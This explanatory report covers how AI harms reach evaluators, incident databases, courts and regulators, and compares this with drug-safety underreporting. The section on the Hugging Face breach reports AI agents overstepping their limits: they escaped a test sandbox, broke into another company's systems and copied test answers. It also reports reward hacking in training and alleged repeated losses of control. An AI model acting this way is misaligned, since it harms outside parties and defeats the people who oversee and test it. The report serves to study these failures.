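| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Transluce controls the text; redactions possible, and nothing about internal-only models |

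Evaluators differ most in how freely they can investigate. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Transluce writes that its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused.

At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom the company has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a launch might well say nothing. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack,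 where staff discussed the flattering update. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Evaluators can have wide access and still be unable to show the public their evidence. Over eleven weeks, METR staff at Anthropic held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the redaction categories it had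 announced three weeks earlier were narrow.

A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to provide the unredacted report, saying the missing information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Transluce's agreement is better in one respect, because a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings.

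Money is another possible source of bias. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for its assessment but no other payment, and Transluce is taking only computing and workspace from OpenAI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it delays a warning to people the flaw is already harming.

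Embedded evaluators can find incidents that no victim would have reported. An evaluator with the right transcripts could have found Claude's break-ins or the false tip in Philadelphia without waiting for a complaint.

Evaluators are less well placed to learn what happens to the public. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so an evaluator could do the job well without ever reading a customer's message. Access to customers' chats would help, but it wouldn't show what happened afterwards. In the invented case from Porto, an evaluator who read the chat would see the chatbot's bad advice but would need to hear from the man's daughter to learn about the stroke.

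## Which cases reach journalists, incident databases and regulators?

In the invented case from Porto, the insurer apologized to the daughter and closed her complaint. She could still take her screenshot to a newspaper, a lawyer or a public authority, and any of them could put the case on record. But reporters look for a story, lawyers for a claim they can win, and officials can act only where the law lets them. The harms that become public therefore differ in fairly predictable ways from those that don't.

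### How the databases gather cases

By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Much of the difference comes from how the two collect cases. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check each one. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of related articles from a news-tracking service, and language models classify them as incidents, hazards or neither.

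Automation covers more of the news but lets in more clutter, such as trend pieces and general warnings. A search of the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 returned 77 matches, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and general articles. *Whose Risks Count?* combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, as they stood in early September 2026. After cleanup, the combined records contained 9,001 separate incidents, of which the OECD's monitor alone supplied 6,129.

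Most submissions to the AI Incident Database come from just 123 named contributors, who have sent an average of 40 each, though the number varies widely. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters send one report, while a handful have sent hundreds, and that the most active are or were editors of the database. Most of the top contributors come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim.

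The interests of these few people affect what the database contains. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and warned that the focus on policing might reflect the interests of the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. A difference between that count and the count for, say, welfare software might therefore reflect what the editors chose to submit, not how often each kind of incident happens.

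The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public concern. In March 2025 the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident. The founders had hoped these counts would show how much interest an incident had aroused, but one prolific submitter often adds most of the articles about an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. Richards and colleagues therefore did not treat the counts as a key factor in their analysis.

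Companies rarely add their side. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a report tagged as a response, which the database defines as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. Just five of the 163 tagged reports met that definition, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Many of the others recorded what victims, legislators or other outsiders had said, or quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had pressed for comment.

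Companies also report few incidents to their investors. Firms listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had themselves reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a crash or a false answer, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. According to the study, a harm appears in the filings mainly when somebody can make the company pay for it.

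### Which harms make the news

Mengesha and colleagues rate how likely different kinds of incident are to get into a public database. The ratings are reasoned judgements, not measured probabilities:

| Chance of inclusion | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic and new; plainly caused by AI; a vocal English-speaking victim with money or connections | An American chatbot gives a shocking reply, the screenshot goes viral and the company issues a statement |
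| Moderate | Somebody notices and records the harm, but it is hard to blame on AI or to make public | A biased algorithm that comes to light through a court case |
| Low | Slow and spread over many people; poor or remote victims; no institution that keeps a record | A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country marks down certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern |

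A credit-scoring model may well do more damage than a chatbot's shocking reply. But no single applicant has the money to pursue a case, and a reporter who heard about one refused loan would struggle to make a story of it.

These filters can distort conclusions about who AI harms and how often. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases and found that most had harmed people who were not using the system. The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 cases, many of them deepfakes. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that the victim was usually the user.

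Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the nature of generative AI, which is plausible because people who make deepfakes usually mean to deceive or humiliate someone else. But the overall picture, in which bystanders are harmed but users mostly are not, is less reliable. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that build up over time, such as isolation, addiction and the loss of critical thinking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may fall largely on users. Sensational and familiar harms, such as deepfake impersonations, may also be over-reported.

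Complaints to a company come mostly from its users, while news reports also cover many people harmed by products they never used. The girls in Almendralejo, for example, could not have complained through the app that produced the fake nudes, but their story reached newspapers and the AI Incident Database.

Social media can reveal cases before newspapers report them, but it adds its own bias. *Scheming in the wild* warns that users of X, its only source of posts, tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. Coding agents are therefore probably over-represented, while consumer chatbots and AI in healthcare, education and government are under-represented. A programmer whose agent deletes a database is more likely to know where to post the transcript, and to have followers who will understand it, than a ward clerk whose scheduling software keeps losing appointments.

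### What a lawsuit needs

A court can order a company to hand over documents that reporters would not otherwise see, so an investigator can learn more from one lawsuit than from many articles. But few people harmed by a chatbot can sue successfully. A successful suit usually requires serious harm, the chats that led to it, someone entitled to sue and a lawyer willing to take the case.

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, by the founder of the AI Incident Database, points out that damages require a proven harm (McGregor, 2026). A death is the hardest harm to dispute, although the family still has to show that the chatbot contributed to it. The New York Times uncovered mental health crises in ChatGPT users, and most of those users survived. They may have lost a job, a marriage or weeks of their lives, but a defendant could dispute the value and cause of each loss.

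The chats must also survive, and somebody has to find them. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the high-profile suicide cases in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involve teenagers. Teenagers may be at greater risk, but they also tend to live with parents who may be able to unlock the phone, who have the right to sue and who badly want to know what happened. If a divorced man of 58 dies after similar conversations, his brother may close the account without reading them.

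American lawyers who represent injured people often work for a share of the damages. Suppose a lawyer would receive a third, expects to spend $300,000 and thinks the case has a 30% chance of winning. The case is worth taking only if the damages would exceed $3 million. A teenager's death might bring that much, but two weeks in a psychiatric ward probably would not.

Cases that pass all these filters may still reveal little. Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers' mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement gives families money sooner and spares them a trial, but evidence that would have come out at trial may stay private.

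State attorneys general can sue without a bereaved client or a share of the damages. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. Such suits can cover people who each lost too little to interest a private lawyer. But most attorneys general are elected, which gives them a reason to choose harms that voters already worry about.

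Lawsuits also affect what companies write down. McGregor argues that the firms best placed to understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them, because a candid account could become evidence against them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits were pending. Instead of incident reports, many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which serve part of the same purpose without using the word "harm".

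McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could get faults fixed that would otherwise go unrecorded, but it could also leave fewer records for an outside investigator or the next family that sues.

News reports, lawsuits and incident databases are less independent than they seem, because reporters cover lawsuits and the databases collect what reporters write. Someone who finds teenage suicides in court filings, newspapers and the OECD's incident monitor may be counting the same few cases three times.

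### What companies must report by law

A legal duty could in principle bring in cases that no journalist or lawyer would pick up. The main laws apply to few companies and few kinds of harm:

| Rule | Who must report | Threshold | Who judges | What the public must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or deploy them | A "serious incident" | The company, then a national authority | Nothing |
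| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers, but not deployers | A "serious incident" | The company, then the EU's AI Office | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm and certain security breaches and losses of control | The company, then the state's Office of Emergency Services | No individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of models that exceed a cost and computing threshold | Similar to California's | The company, then a new state office called DIGIT | No individual reports |

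Under all of these rules, the company first decides whether an incident must be reported. If it doesn't report one, an official who would disagree has to learn of it some other way, usually from the victim or the press. The incident is then subject to the same filters that the legal duty was supposed to bypass.

The EU also has a code of practice on how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations. It asks providers of the most powerful models to keep collecting and analysing data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Two companies with identical problems could therefore both follow the code and report different trends.

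Wei and Heim add China to Mengesha and colleagues' short list of places with AI-specific reporting duties. China's August 2023 rules require generative AI providers to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Reports of illegal content will cover whatever the state has banned, which may have little to do with what has hurt users.

The two American laws concern catastrophes, security and loss of control, so they don't cover the harms in most of the lawsuits. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide, for example, would normally fall outside them. In July 2026 it became clear that the laws could also miss the kind of event they were meant for.

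### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that the models found a weakness in a server that supplied software packages, got beyond the sandbox's network boundaries and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. There they accessed the solutions to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

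Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, KQED reported. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The public did not know whose AI was responsible until five days later, when OpenAI revealed that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses these disclosures to argue for better rules on sharing information.

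The story came out because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack and spoke up, and then OpenAI did too. As an AI company, Hugging Face is presumably better than most organisations at recognising such an attack. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached about Claude's break-ins had noticed anything. If OpenAI's agents had attacked an organisation like those, whether the story came out would have depended on OpenAI.

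California's SB 53 did not require a report of the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach would not have triggered the frontier AI laws of Illinois or New York either, according to AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* criticizes the law for asking for little more than a summary even when a report is required.

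OpenAI notified the EU's authorities. But GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and earned a reward for completing the task. Developers who train agents in similar ways could check for the same problem, but they know about it because OpenAI investigated voluntarily.

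OpenAI's account may also cover only a small part of what happened in its tests. California sued the company on 16 November over the breach and its conduct afterwards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, the breach is one of more than 80 incidents, and probably unusual in having a victim who could announce it.

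### Where to set the threshold

After the breach, even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SB 53 was a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. State senator Scott Wiener thinks the narrower approach was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

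GovAI would extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that laws specify which data developers must keep, and that independent investigators examine the most serious cases. It wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which might have shortened the five days of uncertainty in July. To encourage companies to report early and candidly, it suggests trying out a legal safe harbour for those that do.

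Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, object to how the law determines who must report incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) they argue that the cost and computing power behind a model are inadequate measures of what an agent built on it can do. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see what happens on other people's machines, so requiring only developers to report would miss such an incident. Matias and Zhang want the law to take into account an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, and they want reports collected from the whole supply chain.

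There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold high. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. If 200,000 agents each produced one reportable near miss a year, and an official spent half an hour on each, reviewing the reports would take nearly 60 people working full time. Most reports would concern trivial errors, and a serious case could easily get lost. Companies that expect to be punished for each near miss also have a reason not to look for any. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries are rarely meant for both learning and punishment, because the two call for opposite designs.

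McGregor advises governments, for political reasons, to begin with AI security incidents and broaden the system later. He argues that governments already know how to collect reports of security flaws and companies broadly accept it, whereas a public list of harms would expose powerful firms to lawsuits. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting that would be voluntary at first.

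A security-first system would have covered the Hugging Face breach but none of the deaths over which families have sued. If it never broadened, official figures would make hacking look like the main harm from AI. Concern about overload is a good reason to limit how many cases officials investigate in full, but a weaker reason not to collect reports of the rest. If California's figure is right, reporting every loss of control in OpenAI's tests would have produced about 80 reports, which a small office could read.

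### Crash reports from automated cars

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since 2021 required companies to report certain crashes of cars that drive themselves or assist the driver. A company must report a self-driving car's crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused, for example, specified property damage, an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital. These facts are fairly easy to check, so companies have less room for judgement than they would under a phrase like "serious incident".

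But companies can report only the crashes they know about, and NHTSA warns that carmakers differ widely in how much data their vehicles record and transmit. A maker whose cars send data automatically may learn of a crash within minutes, while another may learn of it only if a customer complains. NHTSA also says that first reports can be incomplete or wrong, and that one crash can produce several reports when more than one company files or when new information arrives.

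Suppose two carmakers sell equally safe driver-assistance systems, and each has 1,000 reportable crashes in a year. The first maker's cars transmit data in 95% of crashes, so it files 950 reports. The second relies on complaints, learns of 10% of its crashes and files 100. Both have obeyed the law, but the first appears more than nine times as dangerous. An AI company that keeps and searches its logs resembles the first carmaker, and one that deletes them after thirty days is closer to the second.

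Reports about driverless taxis should be more complete, because the operator owns the car and will find out if it is damaged. NHTSA recorded 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

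The mileage is the weak part of that calculation. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 total from the distance covered by Waymo, the largest operator, and Waymo's share of all driverless miles. For that share, they averaged 49%, from industry mileage data, and 68%, which is Waymo's share of the crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as other operators and reports its crashes as fully. With 49% alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with 68% about 7.5. The rate falls in either case, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on Waymo's share of the miles, which the companies could publish.

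## What has drug safety learned from missing reports?

Regulators began collecting reports of suspected drug reactions after the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, when a sedative that women took in pregnancy caused severe birth defects. The systems still depend largely on voluntary reports, known as spontaneous reporting. Over the decades, researchers have measured how many reactions go unreported, asked doctors why they didn't report them and tried paying them to report, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI harms.

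### How a reaction reaches a regulator

Suppose a woman in Ohio notices her skin has turned yellow two weeks after starting a new antibiotic. She can report this herself to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, through its MedWatch programme. The FDA encourages her to take the form to her doctor, who can add details from her medical record. But the doctor doesn't have to fill it in, as *Could chiropractors screen for adverse drug events in the community?* explains. If either of them tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer must by law forward the report to the FDA, according to *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics*. The woman, her pharmacist and her doctor may each report the same reaction, so the FDA can receive three reports about one patient.

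In March 2026 the FDA launched a public dashboard for searching these reports, saying its older systems had been fragmented and had created blind spots. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32.8 million reports on launch day. Consumers had sent 48% of them and health professionals 48.8%, though the dashboard counts manufacturers' reports as coming from professionals. More than a third of the reports don't give the patient's age. The database has no reliable figures for how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate a harm rate from it.

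### How many reactions go unreported

To measure underreporting, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. They might, for example, go through the records of every patient on a hospital ward, list the drug reactions they find, and check how many reached the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared intensive data collection with the reports received. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

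Serious reactions went unreported only somewhat less often. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for the more serious ones. Another 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs had a median of 85%. The general practice studies therefore give some support to the idea that people report harms when enough is at stake, but the hospital studies give none.

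The 94% is a median across studies and doesn't apply to any one drug. Sixty reports of liver failure from the Ohio woman's antibiotic would mean 1,000 cases if 94% went unreported, but about 333 if 82% did and 3,000 if 98% did. Half the studies found shares outside the range of 82% to 98%. The intensive counts can also miss reactions, for instance if a patient never mentioned a symptom, which would make the true share of missing reports higher.

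### Why doctors don't report

In 1976 the British drug-safety physician Bill Inman proposed a list of reasons that became known as the "seven deadly sins" of under-reporting. Other researchers have since expanded it well beyond seven. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, looked for these reasons in 65 studies from 36 countries:

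| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report or how, or thinking only serious reactions count | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that any drug on the market must be safe | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
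| Insecurity (a later addition) | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| Legal worries | Fear of becoming involved in a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Thinking that one report makes no difference | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Money | Wanting payment for reporting | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| Ambition | Wanting to publish the cases oneself | 3.1% | 15.9% |

In 86% of the studies, some respondents gave ignorance of the rules as a reason for not reporting. A little over a third of respondents in those studies did so. Age, sex and profession made little difference.

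The surveys also have a selection effect. Response rates were as low as 16.4%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who hadn't answered. A doctor who is too busy to report a reaction is probably also too busy to fill in a questionnaire about not reporting, so these figures may underestimate how common lethargy is.

### What patients add

Patients' reports and doctors' reports have different strengths. A doctor can supply the diagnosis, the blood test results and a list of the patient's other medicines. The patient knows when the symptom started and how it affected her daily life, and she may report something she was too embarrassed to mention to her doctor.

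Most patients don't know that they can report side effects. In a survey of 1,600 people in Wales, 18.4% said they knew how to report one to the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's equivalent of MedWatch. A review of 21 studies, described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* (2016), found similar confusion elsewhere. Patients who did report often wanted to spare others the same experience, so patient reporting depends partly on altruism.

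When more patients report, the mix of reports changes. The number of reports about ADHD medicines in Germany grew between 2017 and 2018, probably because new European rules required companies to pass on non-serious cases. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that most of the growth came from consumers and from non-serious reactions. Anyone who looked only at the share of serious cases would have thought the medicines were becoming safer.

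The choice of reporting system can also affect which drugs are reported most. *Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems* looked at two systems available to some hospitals in British Columbia. In one, two dyes for medical scans and a diabetes drug made up nearly half of the reports. In the other, the three most reported drugs were two blood-pressure medicines and a blood thinner, which together made up only 12%.

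### Attempts to get more reports

Researchers have tried teaching doctors, reminding them, paying them and fining them. Routledge and Bracchi (2023), in *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions*, reviewed the evidence, which includes these examples:

| What researchers tried | Effect on reports | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly educational programmes (five randomised trials pooled) | 3.5 times as many | Weak evidence of any lasting effect |
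| About £2.71 per report for junior doctors | Almost 50 times as many, from a very low base | Reports fell substantially within six weeks of the fee ending |
| Forms close at hand, plus reminders | About five times as many | Fell rapidly once the spoken reminders stopped |
| Two lottery tickets per report for doctors in Sweden | From 39 to 62 a year, apparently not statistically significant | Not known |
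| A pharmacy campaign aimed at patients in Scotland | No increase | No increase in the next 12 months either |
| Regular feedback to Welsh family doctors, measured against a national benchmark | An increase | At least four years |

The pooled result, a 3.5-fold increase in reporting, is the most trustworthy, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 7.1 and journals are more likely to publish successful trials. If 6% of reactions were reported at first, an increase of that size would bring the share to 21%, leaving nearly four-fifths unreported. Some of the larger increases started from very few reports. A campaign in Rhode Island raised reports more than 17-fold in two years, but the state's doctors had sent only 31 in 1981.

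More reports don't necessarily mean more useful ones. A hospital in the Chinese province of Henan paid staff 20 renminbi for each report and fined them 50 for each one they withheld. Reports rose more than ninefold, but the number of serious ones did not increase. France required doctors to report certain reactions, but Routledge and Bracchi know of no data on whether the law worked. France later ranked 13th of 36 high-income countries for reports per inhabitant.

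The Welsh scheme may have lasted because the feedback never stopped. García-Abeijon and colleagues say the main reasons for under-reporting are easy to change, but they also found little had changed since their 2009 review. A company that runs one campaign about its report button should expect only a brief rise in reports.

### Finding a signal without knowing the rate

Regulators have learned to get something out of reports even when most are missing and nobody knows how many people took the drug. They compare how prominent a reaction is among the reports about one drug with how prominent it is among the reports about all other drugs. This is disproportionality analysis. Here is an invented example for the antibiotic:

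| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The antibiotic | 20 | 80 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,800 |

For the antibiotic, the odds that a report concerns liver failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For other drugs they are 100 to 9,800, or about 0.0102. Dividing 0.25 by 0.0102 gives the reporting odds ratio:

reporting odds ratio = (20 × 9,800) ÷ (80 × 100) = 24.5

A ratio of 1 would mean that liver failure is no more prominent for the antibiotic than for other drugs, so 24.5 is a good reason to investigate.

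The method works because several unknowns cancel out. If twice as many people took the antibiotic, it would have about 40 reports of liver failure and 160 of other reactions, and the ratio would still be 24.5. The ratio would also stay the same if doctors reported half as many cases of liver failure and half as many of the drug's other reactions.

Publicity about one reaction doesn't cancel out. Suppose a television programme links the antibiotic to liver failure, and doctors now report cases they would otherwise have let pass. The 20 reports become 40 and the ratio doubles to 49, although no more patients have been harmed. The usual safeguard, a 95% confidence interval, doesn't help because it allows for chance but not for bias. It moves from about 14–42 to about 32–75, which excludes the original ratio.

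The ratio also reaches 49 if the manufacturer improves the drug with a coating that prevents nausea and cuts the other reports from 80 to 40, because liver failure then makes up a larger share of the drug's reports. If a scandal about a different drug adds 900 reports of liver failure to the bottom row, the antibiotic's ratio drops to 2.45, an effect that *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* calls masking. The review also describes a ripple effect, in which publicity about one drug brings in reports about similar drugs.

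### Does publicity really change the numbers?

Researchers have documented stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or outreach rather than by more harm. An Australian study found that reporting odds ratios rose after media coverage linked a sleeping drug to amnesia and strange behaviour during sleep. In Italy, three out of four official warnings led to more reports. After FDA warnings about statins, which lower cholesterol, reports of the reactions named in the warnings increased but reports about statins in general did not, a pattern that inflates the reporting odds ratio.

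It is less clear how common the effect is. In *Stimulated Reporting* (2014), which cites these studies, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert. For 43 of them, they could also pick a sham alert, a date five quarters earlier on which nothing had happened. Reports rose by at least half in the two quarters after 7 of the 43 real alerts and 7 of the 43 sham ones. They concluded that alerts don't significantly affect most reporting.

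This clever design has a serious weakness. The year after each sham alert was also the year before the real one, so if a surge of reports prompted the FDA to issue its alert, the surge counted as an effect of the sham. This probably explains why, over four quarters, reports of the specific reactions mentioned in the alerts rose by a median of 59.3% after the sham dates and fell by 4.8% after the real ones. Four of the five researchers also worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., whose software analyses FDA reports and which stood to gain if the reports proved reliable. Still, the study does show that a rise after an alert is often no larger than the drug's ordinary ups and downs. Similarly, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, found no immediate jump when European regulators put 11 substances on a public watch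 list, but did find a gradual increase.

Many drug-safety textbooks also describe a Weber effect, in which reports about a new drug climb for about two years and then fall as doctors lose interest. An analyst could correct for this pattern if it were reliable, but the evidence is mixed. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) tested for it in 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010 and did not find it, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*. *Diverging Safety Signals*, which covers three treatments for a muscle-wasting disease in the EU, found the pattern in one. An investigator who sees complaints about a two-year-old product decline therefore needs further evidence before attributing the decline to lost interest.

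### What biased reports have caught

Despite these faults, reports have helped to take many dangerous drugs off the market. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that anecdotal reports were the best evidence available before 72% of the withdrawals. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last group contains only 26 drugs.

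The study shows that regulators act on reports, but not how often they are right to do so. It includes only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on sale and alarming reports that came to nothing. Regulators in different countries often made different decisions. They withdrew only 43 of the drugs worldwide, and 179 in just one country. African countries withdrew drugs less often than countries on other continents, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute partly to weaker regulators. Faster reporting didn't produce faster decisions. For drugs launched after 1960, the median delay between the first published report and the first withdrawal was three years, and it didn't consistently shorten.

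Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination shows how biased reports can support a sound conclusion. In the spring of 2021, authorities in Israel and the United States received reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had recently had an mRNA vaccine. Vaccines were in the news every day, which could have prompted more people to report, so a large number of reports proved little. But the cases clustered in teenage boys and young men, usually within a few days of the second dose. General publicity would not explain that pattern, because it would have brought in reports about both sexes, all ages and both doses.

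Officials also knew roughly how many cases of myocarditis to expect in young men without any vaccine. Missing reports can only make a count too low, so if confirmed cases still exceed the expected number, the excess is probably real. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, and studies of health records later confirmed the link. The reports would have been far weaker evidence without a known background rate and a way to confirm each case.

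### Why regulators also search medical records

Passive reporting works best for reactions that are rare and striking. A family doctor who sees a patient turn yellow after starting an antibiotic will probably wonder about the antibiotic. But suppose a painkiller raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 10 to 12 per 1,000 patients. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see one extra heart attack every ten years and have no reason to suspect the painkiller. A comparison of health records for 100,000 people on the drug and 100,000 similar people who don't take it would show about 1,200 heart attacks a year against 1,000, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

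Something like this happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system, now called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and health records. *Adverse drug reactions monitoring* describes active surveillance as an organised effort to find reactions, which yields more detail than waiting for reports.

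Active monitoring didn't replace passive reporting. A records search starts with a question, such as whether a particular painkiller causes heart attacks, and one doctor's strange report may prompt that question. Heart attacks are common even without the drug, and the AI harms most like them are also common without AI, such as loneliness or poor exam results. Few people would blame a chatbot for either, so complaints are a poor way to find out whether chatbots make these problems more common.

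### Reports about AI medical devices

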